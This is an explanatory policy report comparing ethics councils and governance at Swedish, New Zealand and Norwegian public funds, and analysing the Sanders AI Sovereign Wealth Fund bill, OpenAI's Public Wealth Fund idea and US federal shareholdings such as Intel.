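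The council can recommend excluding a company, but each fund's board or chief executive decides, as AP3's *Excluded companies* explains. A fund can therefore adapt the advice. The council recommended excluding cannabis companies because of a United Nations drugs convention. AP2 excluded only those that sell cannabis for non-medical use, since the convention allows medical and scientific use. AP2 has also gone further than the council by selling its shares in tobacco companies and in companies that maintain or modernise nuclear weapons.

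The Swedish council is less independent of the fund managers than Norway's panel of outside experts, because a Swedish member who argues for a costly exclusion has to press their own employer to accept it. But ministers have less control over the Swedish council. They do not choose its members, and because the funds created it by agreement, no ministry can suspend it by changing its guidelines.

The Swedish parliament, the Riksdag, does have power over the funds. It closed AP1 at the end of 2025, divided its assets equally between AP3 and AP4, and moved the assets of a smaller fund, AP6, into AP2. The council now has three owners instead of four, and presumably three board members. The council maintained in AP3's *The Council on Ethics of the Swedish National Pension Funds summarises an eventful year* that the change does not affect its mission, direction or resources. The claim about resources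 is the most open to doubt, since three funds now have to cover the costs that four used to share, although they manage the same money.

### How long the Swedish council talks

Twice a year the Swedish council screens the foreign companies whose shares or bonds the funds own, looking for breaches of international conventions. In 2025 it screened 3,007 companies and found signs of a breach at 55, according to AP2's *Sustainability Report 2025* (2026).

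When the council identifies a breach, it starts a dialogue with the company. If a Swedish fund invested in the shoe manufacturer that takes its workers' passports, the council would want the manufacturer to return the passports, compensate the workers and change how it recruits. These demands fit the Graver Committee's duty to influence companies better than its duty to avoid complicity.

The council recommends exclusion only as a last resort. In 2025 it was in dialogue with 60 companies over breaches. It closed seven dialogues because the companies had met its objectives, and it recommended no new exclusions. AP3 reported that in 2024 the council held 77 dialogues, closed eight and recommended one exclusion. That year Norges Bank excluded 14 companies on its own council's advice, from a fund with nearly three times as many companies.

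AP1 normally gave a company four years to solve a problem before excluding it, according to AP1's *Our investments*. If every dialogue ended within four years, with either a solution or an exclusion, about 15 of the 60 would have ended in 2025. Some may have lapsed because the funds sold the shares, but judging by the figures, many talks seem to run longer. That is reasonable if the companies are slowly improving. However, the funds also keep earning money from companies that have not yet fixed their problems, and the Swedish rules have no equivalent of Norway's public observation to identify those companies.

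The council can act quickly after a disaster. In January 2019 a dam collapsed at Vale's mine in Brumadinho, Brazil, killing people. By 21 February the council had recommended excluding the company, and AP1 had begun selling 407 million kronor of Vale's shares and bonds (Fixsen and Reeve, 2019, *Swedish pension fund cuts Vale from portfolio after Council on Ethics recommended exclusion*).

The Swedish council, like Norway's, spent much of its time in 2025 on issues related to war. It talked to companies with links to conflict areas, checked facts and published a joint statement of what the funds expect of these companies.

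### New Zealand's duty to protect its reputation

New Zealand's Parliament set up the New Zealand Superannuation Fund (NZ Super Fund) in 2001 to help pay for the pensions of an ageing population. A state body called the Guardians of New Zealand Superannuation (the Guardians) manages it. The fund was worth NZ$94 billion in August 2026.

The act requires the Guardians to invest on a prudent, commercial basis. In doing so, they must follow best practice in managing the portfolio, maximise returns without undue risk to the fund as a whole, and avoid "prejudice to New Zealand's reputation as a responsible member of the world community". In *Nazzal v Guardians of New Zealand Superannuation* (2026), the New Zealand High Court judge thought the last duty unique among comparable funds, both because it is in a statute and because it concerns reputation.

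A duty to protect a reputation differs from a duty to avoid complicity. Suppose two companies in the fund use forced labour, and newspapers around the world cover only one of them. The fund is equally complicit in both, but only the company in the news is likely to embarrass New Zealand. The Guardians reduced this difference by judging companies against the UN Global Compact, whose principles include respecting human rights and avoiding complicity in abuses. Campaigners who objected to the fund's investments in Western Sahara argued that such standards could not replace the duty in the act. In 2021 the High Court disagreed and upheld the policy.

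Staff do the screening. An investment committee recommends exclusions, and senior executives, including the head of sustainable investment, have authority to carry them out. In 2021, after years of letters from the Palestinian Solidarity Network, a campaign group, the Guardians excluded five Israeli banks that had financed settlements in the West Bank. An internal paper found an unacceptable risk that the banks were in severe and continuing breach of two Global Compact principles, and the Guardians thought talking to the banks was unlikely to help. Norway excluded five Israeli banks four years later.

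Parliament kept ministers out of these decisions. While it was considering the bill in 2001, officials warned that if ministers could direct the fund on ethics, governments "could potentially present political investment preferences as ethical directions". The act therefore leaves the content of the ethical policy to the Guardians and limits the directions a minister can give. In return, the Guardians must publish a policy and follow it. Their chair and chief executive certify each year whether the fund has complied, and an independent reviewer reports to Parliament every five years.

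### How the policy lost its standards

In June 2022 the Guardians shortened their policy "to reduce content to aid clarity and focus on key procedures". That edit and later ones removed the flow charts that set out the procedure and the references to the Global Compact. The policy kept a test for exclusion, a "serious risk of material breach of standards of good corporate practice", but did not define it. It listed 13 factors that staff could consider, including the effect on returns, what other investors were doing and "other relevant factors".

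The Palestinian Solidarity Network was by then asking the fund to sell its holdings in four more companies: Airbnb, Booking Holdings, Expedia and Motorola Solutions. The four holdings were worth about NZ$191 million, or roughly 0.2 percent of the fund. All four companies appeared in a United Nations database of businesses connected with Israeli settlements. In June 2024 the chief executive replied that none of them met the fund's exclusion threshold.

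Three campaigners went to court, where Justice Mount could not find a threshold. Executives had variously written that they looked for a severe breach of human rights standards, direct involvement, or the actual construction of settlements. None of these tests was in the policy. The Guardians maintained in court that they had made no decision about the four companies, which was hard to reconcile with the chief executive's letter.

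The Guardians argued that courts should not review such matters, or should review them only lightly. The judge replied that Parliament had imposed legal duties and courts decide whether public bodies have met them. The policy had to make clear who takes a decision, by what process and against which standards, because otherwise nobody could check whether the fund had followed it. On 13 April 2026 the court declared the relevant parts of both policy documents unreasonable and unlawful.

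The court left the decision on the four companies to the Guardians instead of ordering the fund to sell anything. The Guardians must decide under a lawful policy, though the judge doubted that they could legally go on refusing to decide. They chose not to appeal. On 14 August they published a new policy and promised to review the four companies under it, according to NZ Super Fund's *Guardians publishes updated Sustainable Investment policy documents* (2026).

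New Zealand's law kept ministers out of the fund's ethical decisions, but it did not stop the fund's own managers from weakening the rules. Nobody outside the fund had to approve the 2022 changes, and it took almost four years and a lawsuit to undo them. Still, the campaigners could sue without showing that the investments had harmed them personally, because the judge accepted that the lawfulness of the policy was a matter of public interest.

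### The three countries compared

The table shows Norway as it was before the suspension of November 2025.

| | Norway | Sweden | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges companies | Five outside experts; Norges Bank nominates them and the ministry appoints them | A board with one member from each fund, whom its chief executive appoints | The fund's own staff |
| Legal basis | Guidelines that the ministry can amend | An agreement among the funds, which have a legal duty of exemplary management | An act of Parliament that citizens can enforce in court |
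| Who decides | Norges Bank's Executive Board | Each fund's board or chief executive | Senior staff, on the investment committee's recommendation |
| What the public sees | Each decision, with the council's full reasoning | Annual reports, joint statements and a list of recommended exclusions | The policy, a yearly statement of compliance and a review every five years |
| Preferred tool | Exclusion or observation | Long dialogue, often with other investors | Dialogue and voting, with exclusion in "limited cases" |

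Only Norway's arrangement made disagreement between a fund and its advisers visible. New Zealand's fund has no outside adviser, and in Sweden the advice comes from colleagues. The secrecy that Norway's review committee proposed in October 2026 would make the Norwegian system more like the other two.

### The campaign after the Christchurch attack

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. The video stayed online for nearly an hour before the police alerted the company, whose algorithms had not detected it. Copies reached millions of people.

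Within days, NZ Super Fund and four other public investors in New Zealand, which together managed more than NZ$90 billion, called on Facebook, Google and Twitter to act. The fund usually talks to companies in private but deliberately went public this time. It kept to a single aim, stronger controls against live-streaming and spreading such material, to make it easier for other investors to join. Eventually 105 did, including the four Swedish AP funds. Together they managed about NZ$13.5 trillion, according to NZ Super Fund's own evaluation, *Collaborative Engagement with the Social Media Companies* (2021). That sum covers everything the investors managed, not only their shares in the three companies.

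The investors wrote to the chairs of the three boards. Executives met them and assured them that controls were improving, but no company would let them meet a director. By the first anniversary, attackers in Germany and Thailand had also broadcast their killings. The coalition published an open letter on 20 March 2020, asking for clear lines of responsibility for the problem and enough staff and money to deal with it. It kept asking to meet directors, at one point through Northern Trust, an American asset manager among the ten largest shareholders, but the companies still refused.

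A coalition of this size would normally threaten to propose a resolution or to vote directors out. The fund ruled out both because of the companies' share structures. Suppose a company has 1,000 shares and its founder owns 120 of them, each carrying ten votes, while every other share carries one. The founder has 1,200 votes and everyone else has 880, so a founder with 12 percent of the shares can outvote all the other shareholders combined.

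Founders controlled Facebook and Alphabet through a second class of shares. Twitter had no such class, and its board also refused to meet the investors, so founder control cannot be the whole explanation. The coalition was also looser than its size suggests. The fund told the others how it intended to vote, and it voted against some directors, but it gave no voting guidance and stressed that the investors were not acting as a group under American securities law. The evaluation does not list selling the shares as an option.

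The fund counted one clear success. In late 2020 Facebook changed the charter of its board's audit and risk committee, requiring it to oversee the sharing of content that violates the company's policies and to work to prevent it as well as limit it. The fund considers this change "directly attributable" to the campaign, which is plausible because it matches the coalition's demand for clear responsibility. But the change only defined what the committee must oversee, and the founder still controlled who sat on the board.

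All three companies also tightened their controls on live-streaming. The investors paid the Brainbox Institute, a New Zealand consultancy, to assess the changes. It found that they were very likely to reduce the spread of a similar video substantially but very unlikely to stop it, because platforms need time to recognise new material. The best defence was cooperation between platforms, which share digital fingerprints of known videos so that each can block copies.

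It is unclear how much of this the investors achieved, because governments were pushing in the same direction. New Zealand and France had persuaded companies to make voluntary commitments known as the Christchurch Call, and Australia had passed a law with fines of up to 10 percent of a company's annual turnover. The investors had no comparable power, and the companies had good reason to pay more attention to legislators than to shareholders they could outvote. But Brainbox thought the Australian law would lead platforms to delete too much, so stronger pressure was not necessarily better.

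The coalition disbanded in October 2021 without having met any directors. The money its members managed had given it access to executives, and publicity had probably helped. But it lacked the votes to remove anyone, so it could not make the companies go further than they chose to.

### Sweden's talks with seven technology companies

In 2020 the Swedish council published its expectations of technology companies, developed with the Danish Institute for Human Rights. NZ Super Fund was among the investors that contributed (Church of England, 2020). The council asks companies to follow the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which set out how businesses should prevent and remedy human rights abuses.

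The council followed this up in 2023 with a three-year campaign aimed at Alibaba, Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Tencent. The investors behind it managed €6.4 trillion, according to AP4's *AP Funds’ Council on Ethics -led collaboration to engage tech giants*. Their aims are broader than the Christchurch coalition's. They want the companies to reduce the human rights risks of their products and business models, including hate speech and misinformation, protect children and other vulnerable groups, and give people a way to seek redress. They measure progress with an index from the research group Ranking Digital Rights.

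Broad aims make it harder to tell whether a campaign has worked. The Christchurch coalition could point to a sentence in a committee charter as a result of its campaign. In its summary of 2025, the Swedish council named no change at any of the seven companies. The limits that founder control places on investors also vary more between companies than before. A large enough group of shareholders could win a vote at Amazon, Apple or Microsoft, where no founder has extra votes, but not at Meta.

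The AP funds have begun to use their votes on AI. In 2025 AP2 supported shareholder proposals on the risks of using outside data unethically to develop AI products, on the human rights effects of AI-driven advertising, and on whether data centres would undermine companies' climate commitments. Amazon shareholders proposed that the company be more open about the effects of AI. These proposals are mostly requests for information, like the Meta proposal that Norges Bank supported in 2026.

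## The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act

The investors who campaigned after the Christchurch attack could not outvote the founders of Facebook and Google. On 18 June 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent US senator from Vermont, introduced a bill that would get around that obstacle by giving the public half of the votes in large AI companies. The companies would have to hand half of their equity to a federal fund, which would vote the shares, appoint directors and help pay for yearly cheques to every American.

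### How companies would pay

A company with 100 shares would have to pay the tax by creating 100 new shares for the Treasury, not by handing over 50 existing ones, as American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains. The public would then own half of the company's 200 shares, each worth about half as much as before, and the company would pay no cash.

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* requires the new shares to match the company's existing classes, which would end most founders' control. For example, a founder with 12 percent of the shares might hold 1,200 of the 2,080 votes, or 58 percent. After the tax, the fund would have 2,080 of 4,160 votes, and the founder's share of the votes would fall to 29 percent. With half the votes, the fund could block anything that needed a majority. It would also usually have a majority of the votes cast, since some shareholders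 never vote.

Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but it would also apply to shares that a company issues later. A company that gave its staff ten shares would owe the fund another ten. If the company bought back shares from private investors, the fund would keep all of its shares, so its stake would rise above half.

### Which companies the bill covers

The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centres, the chips and computers that go into them, advanced robots, or AI models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. It would therefore cover many companies besides the developers of leading models. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) lists Nvidia, Dell, Tesla and Waymo among those that would owe the tax. A maker of warehouse robots with sales of $201 million could owe half of its shares.

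Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off the AI part, under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and the fund would take half of that part only. The two resulting companies could not share directors, lend to each other or form joint ventures. It is hard to see where Google would draw the line, since its AI models are part of its search engine. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) compares the task to separating online from offline business in 1998. A chip maker would have to know which of its chips would end up in AI data centres.

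The bill also bars any entity engaged in any other business from holding the separated company, but it does not define "hold". Read literally, this would stop an insurance company from owning a single share, which is presumably not what the drafters meant.

### Could the fund pay $1,000 a person?

Senator Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion "at current valuations". A 5 percent annual payout would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of roughly 340 million people. The actual payout would depend on what the companies are worth and how the fund gets cash out of them.

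If half of the covered businesses is worth $7 trillion, the whole is worth $14 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two best-known developers, account for a small part of that. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the law professors who devised the tax, wrote in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that each company had announced a trillion-dollar stock market listing. Half of the two companies would be worth $1 trillion and would pay each American about $150 a year. Chip makers and cloud companies would have to supply most of the rest. Investors have priced those companies as a whole, but nobody knows what their AI businesses would be worth alone, 90 days after a forced separation. The tax itself would probably lower the total.

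Sanders said the money would come from the dividends companies pay to shareholders, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*. The fund's shares would earn the same dividends as other shares, so for the fund to receive $350 billion, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in all, or 5 percent of their value. Large American companies pay dividends of less than 2 percent on average, and many AI developers make no profit. If the covered companies paid 1 percent, each person's cheque would be about $200.

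The fund could instead sell shares. The bill says that no payout may require a sale, which Roll Call and Axios read as a ban on selling. But it does not plainly stop the fund's managers from choosing to sell, and Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect regular sales. If dividends paid 1 percent and the fund sold 4 percent of its shares every year to cover the rest of its payout, its stake would fall from half to about a third in ten years, unless the companies issued more shares. Avi-Yonah, a tax scholar at the University of Michigan, pointed out in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (2026) that such a fund might eventually have no revenue left.

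Congress would also have to vote for the payments. The bill allows but does not require it to spend up to 5 percent of the fund's average value each year, less running costs, on cheques and on needs such as health care and housing. Norway spends about 3 percent a year, from a fund that holds shares in thousands of companies across industries.

Sanders answered doubts about profits by saying that the public could not lose, because "We're not buying it. We're getting it" (Munis, *Make AI work for ordinary people*, Fortune, 2026). No public money would be at stake, but a fall in share prices would still hurt people who had come to rely on the cheques.

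### The commission

The Independent Commission for Democratic AI, a seven-member body within the Treasury, would run the fund. The president would appoint each member from a congressional leader's list, with the Senate's consent. The Senate majority leader would write the lists for the chair and for the members representing labour, AI expertise, and public safety or national security. The Speaker of the House would write the lists for the vice chair and the experts in fund management and privacy.

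Sanders's office describes the names as bipartisan, but the bill gives the minority party only a consulting role on five of the seven seats and no role on the other two. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party, but the other three could be independents who agreed with that party.

Commissioners would serve for five years. The bill does not stagger their terms, so one president might replace nearly all of them and the next might replace none. The president could dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". However, the Supreme Court struck down that protection for the FTC eleven days after Sanders introduced the bill, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

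The conflict-of-interest rules would bar commissioners and their families from owning any stake in the covered companies. Nobody who had worked for one of these companies in the previous two years could join the commission, and commissioners could not take a job with one for five years after leaving.

The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. It would appoint as many directors to each company's board as the fund's shares allowed. Directors normally have to act in the interests of the company and its shareholders, but the fund's directors would have to advance the commission's goals, and nobody could sue them for doing so at the shareholders' expense.

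### How the commission differs from an ethics council

The table compares the commission with Norway's Council on Ethics as it was before the suspension of November 2025.

| | Council on Ethics | Independent Commission for Democratic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Advises; Norges Bank decides | Votes half of the shares and names directors |
| Test | Unacceptable risk of contributing to listed serious wrongs | Five broad goals, with no threshold and no order of priority |
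| Money | Must ignore the cost of excluding a company | Manages the fund and must consider solvency |
| Publication | Full reasons alongside each decision | Every vote, at least quarterly, but no reasons |
| Company's right of reply | Sees a draft and can comment | None |
| Leaving a company | Exclusion, with a yearly review | No procedure |
| Members | Five, for four years; Norges Bank nominates and the ministry appoints | Seven, for five years; the president appoints from congressional lists |

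If an AI developer planned to sell surveillance tools to a government that tortures its opponents, the commission could tell its directors to oppose the contract and use its votes to replace the directors who supported it. The Norwegian council could at most have advised the fund to sell its shares, and the developer would have carried on under other owners.

But it would have no duty to do so. None of the five goals mentions human rights or people outside the United States. A commission could decide, within its mandate, that the contract created American jobs and kept the company solvent. The council's criteria were narrow, but a company that met one had a serious problem regardless of its earnings.

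Broad goals are also harder to check. New Zealand's High Court found the NZ Super Fund's policy unlawful because nobody could tell which standards it applied. The American bill would not require the commission to publish a policy. The public would see that the fund had voted against a merger, for example, but would have to guess whether the vote was meant to protect jobs, competition or the fund's payouts.

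The commission would exert much of its influence through the directors it appoints, in meetings that outsiders do not attend. The bill requires a yearly report on the positions taken by "each commissioner serving on the board of directors" of an AI company, but it also bars anyone who serves on such a board from being a commissioner, so read literally, the report would cover nobody. This looks like a drafting mistake, which Congress could fix by requiring reports on the directors the commission appoints.

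The lack of a right of reply matters less than it would in Norway, because the company's other directors could argue with the fund's directors in person. But those arguments would be private, so outsiders could not compare them with the commission's decision.

### The case for the bill

Sanders's main argument, set out in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, is that AI is built on a public resource. Developers trained their models on books, songs, code and conversations that millions of people had produced, mostly without asking or paying them. He argues that Americans should therefore share the wealth from their collective knowledge, as Norway and Alaska share the wealth from their oil.

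Ilya Somin, a law professor, replied in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that almost everything people make, including houses and refrigerators, depends on earlier knowledge. If developers broke copyright law, he argued, the people whose work they used should sue for damages. A federal fund would not compensate those people specifically. The argument from training data also matches the bill poorly, because it supports a claim on companies that train models but not on chip makers. The writers and programmers lived all over the world, but only people in the United States would get the money.

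The argument for a public voice does not depend on where the data came from. Sanders told reporters that the fund's directors could block decisions that would cause widespread job losses. A few executives now make such decisions, and the public has no say until Congress passes a law.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz also see advantages in collecting shares instead of cash. Rich people hold most of their wealth in shares, and a company can report a large gain to its investors while telling the tax authorities it made nothing. The cost would fall mainly on shareholders, who, Axios objected, include ordinary workers with pension accounts. But each person's part of a $7 trillion fund would be worth about $20,600, so on paper anyone with less than about $41,000 in the covered businesses would gain more than they lost. The Norwegian fund would lose half the value of its stakes in the AI businesses of companies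 such as Microsoft and Amazon.

### Tax or expropriation?

The US Constitution's Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property without just compensation. Before Sanders published the bill's text, Somin argued that taking half of a company's stock is plainly a taking even if it is called a tax, since otherwise the government could seize a house by calling the seizure a tax payable in land. He considers it decisive that Sanders wants control of the companies as well as revenue.

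Bearer-Friend and Polcz cite a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore oyster beds. The case supports the idea that a government can collect a tax in goods. It did not involve voting rights, so it does not settle whether a tax can transfer control of a business.

The size of the tax is not unprecedented. A covered company with a profit of $100 would still pay the ordinary corporate tax of 21 percent, and the fund would own half of the remaining $79, leaving private shareholders with $39.50. Norway leaves its oil companies less than that, but it also bears part of their costs, through tax deductions and its direct stakes in fields. The American fund would pay nothing towards the companies' earlier spending. Another difference, which Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute raised in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax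 on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, is that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled.

### Would anyone still invest?

The bill uses gross receipts only to decide which companies are covered, and those companies would pay the tax in shares rather than cash. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* misreads the bill when it warns that a tax on gross receipts would take money that AI companies need for development.

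The more serious problem is raising money afterwards. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, and the fund and private investors each own half. It wants to raise $10 billion by selling new shares, and must give the fund one free share for every share it sells. The company is then worth $110 billion, of which the new investors hold $10 billion. The fund's stake has grown from $50 billion to $55 billion, while the earlier private investors' stake has fallen from $50 billion to $45 billion. Most owners would refuse to lose $5 billion to raise $10 billion unless the new money were extremely profitable, and the company would probably borrow instead.

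AI developers raise enormous sums, so this rule could slow them sharply. Sanders might accept that, since he wants the public to be able to slow AI down and proposed a moratorium on new data centres in March. But if the fund slowed its own companies, it could not also count on their rapid growth to pay for health care and housing.

### Political control

The American Action Forum, a conservative research group, expects a government with seats on every board to favour some companies over others. Suppliers might win contracts through connections in Washington, and companies might ask the government to keep new competitors out. Somin warns the left that it would be giving the same powers to presidents it opposes. DeHaven adds that the government would own companies that it also regulates, buys from and can prosecute. Norway avoided most of that conflict by investing only abroad.

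Supporters reply that the government is already involved in these companies, without clear rules. Bearer-Friend and Polcz think a law with conflict-of-interest rules and public votes offers better protection than private deals between a president and a chief executive. They describe the commission as "modeled on the Federal Reserve", but the resemblance is loose because Federal Reserve governors serve staggered fourteen-year terms.

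The fund would also own half of each of several competing companies. The bill forbids the commission from voting in ways that coordinate their competitive conduct, but American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this when all of the fund's directors have the same goals. The ban could also hinder public safety, because using the commission's votes to make every developer delay a dangerous kind of model might violate it. If the commission delayed only one developer, the others would gain customers.

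### When the goals conflict

A company can give up some profit and still pay dividends, and the bill calls for solvency rather than the highest possible return. *Reason* therefore goes too far in objecting that a fund cannot pay out money while its directors act against the companies' financial interests. But the commission would constantly have to choose between the public's cheques and other goals, such as worker welfare. For example, an AI product that replaced 100,000 office workers might be very profitable, but releasing it would harm those workers. The bill does not specify which goal should take priority.

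R Street expects the cheques to take priority, especially before elections, when a president would want companies to earn enough to fund the promised payment. Nolan, a left-wing labour journalist, reaches a similar conclusion in *An AI-Funded Sovereign Wealth Fund Is Dangerous*. He fears that hundreds of millions of people would start to think like investors in AI and care less about lost jobs or safety. He would rather regulate the companies strictly and tax them in cash.

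The sums involved support this worry. If a safety decision reduced the value of the fund by 10 percent, a full payout would fall by $35 billion, or about $100 a person, and the president would have to explain the loss to every household. In 2025 the Storting suspended exclusions over the mere possibility of an expensive sale, even though Norwegians receive no cheques from their fund. Avi-Yonah also sees a danger in the other direction, because voters might blame the government for any serious harm caused by companies it half owned. That would give politicians a reason to be careful, but only after people had been hurt.

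Avi-Yonah would prefer a golden share, which carries control rights no matter how small a stake it represents. The government could then block decisions without depending on AI profits for its payouts. *Bernie Sanders’ AI sovereign wealth fund plan is good* (2026), from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, describes a different proposal by two of the center's affiliates, who want public institutions to build and run their own AI models.

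### Where the bill stands

The Senate referred the bill to its Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it, according to FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026). It had no cosponsors then, and Roll Call thought it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The bill will lapse unless it becomes law before that Congress ends in early January 2027.

The idea is more popular than the bill's progress suggests. In a June 2026 survey, about seven in ten Americans supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a sovereign wealth fund (Schena, *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Sanders that month and agreed that the public should own part of the AI companies, but rejected a 50 percent stake. OpenAI was reportedly considering a voluntary transfer of 5 percent instead (Polcz and Bearer-Friend, *An AI Tax Could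 Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, 2026).

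## OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund and federal shareholdings

OpenAI published its own plan for sharing AI profits in a 13-page paper of policy ideas on 6 April 2026, ten weeks before Sanders introduced his bill. By that summer the company was talking with the Trump administration about a gift of its shares. The federal government already held shares in dozens of companies, most prominently the chip maker Intel, and its record as a shareholder gives some idea of how it would treat shares in an AI developer.

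### What OpenAI proposed

According to a summary by Corsummit, the paper calls for a nationally managed Public Wealth Fund, with AI companies supplying part of the starting capital. The fund would make long-term investments in AI developers and in ordinary businesses that adopt AI, and could pay its returns to American households. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* quotes OpenAI's wish to include citizens "not invested in financial markets".

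A fund with such a mix of holdings would look more like Norway's than the one Sanders wants, and an ethics council could recommend exclusions from it. But if a few AI companies donated the shares, the fund's holdings would be concentrated in those companies. It would have to sell many of the shares to diversify, which is difficult while a company is privately owned.

OpenAI called its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) and received more than 400 responses. One analyst, Mitchell, objected in *Policy Analysis* that OpenAI had not specified how much companies should contribute to the Public Wealth Fund or how it would be governed. That leaves open who would vote the fund's shares and who would judge the companies it invests in.

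The Windfall Clause, proposed in 2020 by researchers at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, is an ancestor of this idea. Under it, AI companies would sign a binding promise to give away part of their profits if those profits ever exceeded a very high threshold, such as 1 percent of the world's economic output. That is over $1 trillion a year, far more than any company has ever earned, so the promise would cost nothing unless AI transformed the economy. The money was meant to benefit people everywhere, but the recipients would not have owned any part of the companies. By contrast, a company that donates shares gives up something valuable at once, the public's wealth falls if the company does badly, and somebody has to act as the owner.

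### Talks about donated shares

White House officials had been discussing a gift of shares with Sam Altman for more than a year when the talks became public in June 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (2026). On 5 June, Trump described a plan "where the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies". Hours earlier, his former AI adviser, David Sacks, had warned that nationalizing AI would speed up a "corporate-government fusion", according to Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026).

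In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent of its equity. The stake was worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation, according to Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* (2026), a commentary for large investors. Altman had raised the idea with Trump and the commerce and treasury secretaries. OpenAI executives suggested that other developers could give similar stakes, but none was known to have agreed. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed such a stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

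A $42.6 billion stake is worth about $125 per American, and a 5 percent annual payout would give each person about $6. Alaska's oil fund is paying each resident $1,200 this year. AI companies may grow, and Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculated that 2 percent of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. At the same payout rate, that would give each American only about $9 a year. If every company covered by the Sanders bill gave a 5 percent stake, and his office's estimate of their value were right, the payout would reach about $100. Payments this small could not replace anyone's wages, so the main effects of the gifts would be political.

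The national fund that might receive the shares does not exist. In February 2025 Trump signed an executive order giving the Treasury and Commerce Departments 90 days to work on a sovereign wealth fund, and their secretaries promised it would be running within a year. Officials presented plans, but Trump reportedly did not approve them, and in June 2026 the fund existed "only on paper", according to the Better Than Random newsletter essay *Wind of change*. Schena still saw little progress at the end of July. Congress would first have to create a fund, choose an agency with authority to hold donated shares, and decide how the fund may invest, sell and spend, according to American Action Forum's *AI*.

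The talks with OpenAI were still conceptual in July, and there has been no public sign since that the company has handed over any shares. Universal Asset Owners put the chance of a broad AI wealth fund gaining traction within two years at 15 percent, and of a narrow pilot at 45 percent, though these are one publisher's guesses.

By December the administration had turned its attention to Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use. Trump had talked publicly about a federal stake in the company, and White House officials said his comments "should be taken seriously", according to *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026).

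### The Intel stake

The 2022 CHIPS Act pays companies to build chip factories in the United States. In August 2025 the administration converted $8.9 billion of its grants to Intel into shares. The government had promised this money but not yet paid it, so it could become a shareholder without new legislation or new spending. It bought 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, or 9.9 percent of the company. It also received a five-year warrant, a right to buy more shares at $20 each. Intel delivered about two-thirds of the shares when the deal closed and put the rest in escrow, to be released as it meets the milestones of a Pentagon chip programme.

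Intel described the stake as "passive ownership". The government has no seat on the board and no special right to information, and it agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

A promise to vote with the board favors the board. Suppose a company has 100 shares, the government owns ten, and other investors propose that the company publish its safety tests. If the government abstains, the proposal needs 46 of the other 90 votes. If the government votes with a board that opposes the proposal, the proposal needs 51 of those 90, or 57 percent. If the government held AI shares on the same terms as its Intel shares, it would therefore make it harder for investors such as Norges Bank to win votes on AI risks. It could avoid this by abstaining or by splitting its votes in the same proportions as everyone else's.

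The government's Intel stake has been very profitable on paper. In June 2026, Intel's shares traded at around $120 and the stake was worth about $52 billion. By late July it was worth $42 billion, still nearly five times the original sum, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*. Some of the gain may come from the government's involvement, since investors could expect it to help a company it partly owns. The gain does not appear in any budget document, because federal rules record a purchase of shares as spending and make little provision for returns. Any income goes back to the government without a set purpose.

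The Department of Commerce holds the Intel shares, and other agencies hold other stakes. Hillman (2026), in *Washington’s Growing Portfolio*, counted 39 deals worth $27.7 billion between January 2025 and the end of July 2026, 24 of them made by Commerce. By 1 December the government had stakes in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. No agency publishes an official list (Ehsan 2026, *Trump’s Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies*). Among these agencies, only the Development Finance Corporation, which Congress designed for investments abroad, has clear legal authority to own shares.

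Congress set up much closer supervision when the government last owned shares on this scale, during the 2008 financial crisis. It created an oversight panel and a special inspector general who reported on the rescue fund every quarter. The current stakes have no equivalent watchdog. Roytburg also found that accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March 2026. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says that his children manage his assets in a trust. A watchdog could at least have examined the overlap between these purchases and the government's own stake in Intel.

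### How Intel came to agree

The public learned more about the deal when a court unsealed papers from a shareholder lawsuit. According to material prepared for Intel's board, a Commerce Department lawyer warned the company's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The finance chief also heard that "rejection will have consequences", and that the board should consider the benefits of having a friend in the administration, including help with customers. The full minutes remain sealed at Intel's request, so it is unclear how much these messages influenced the board.

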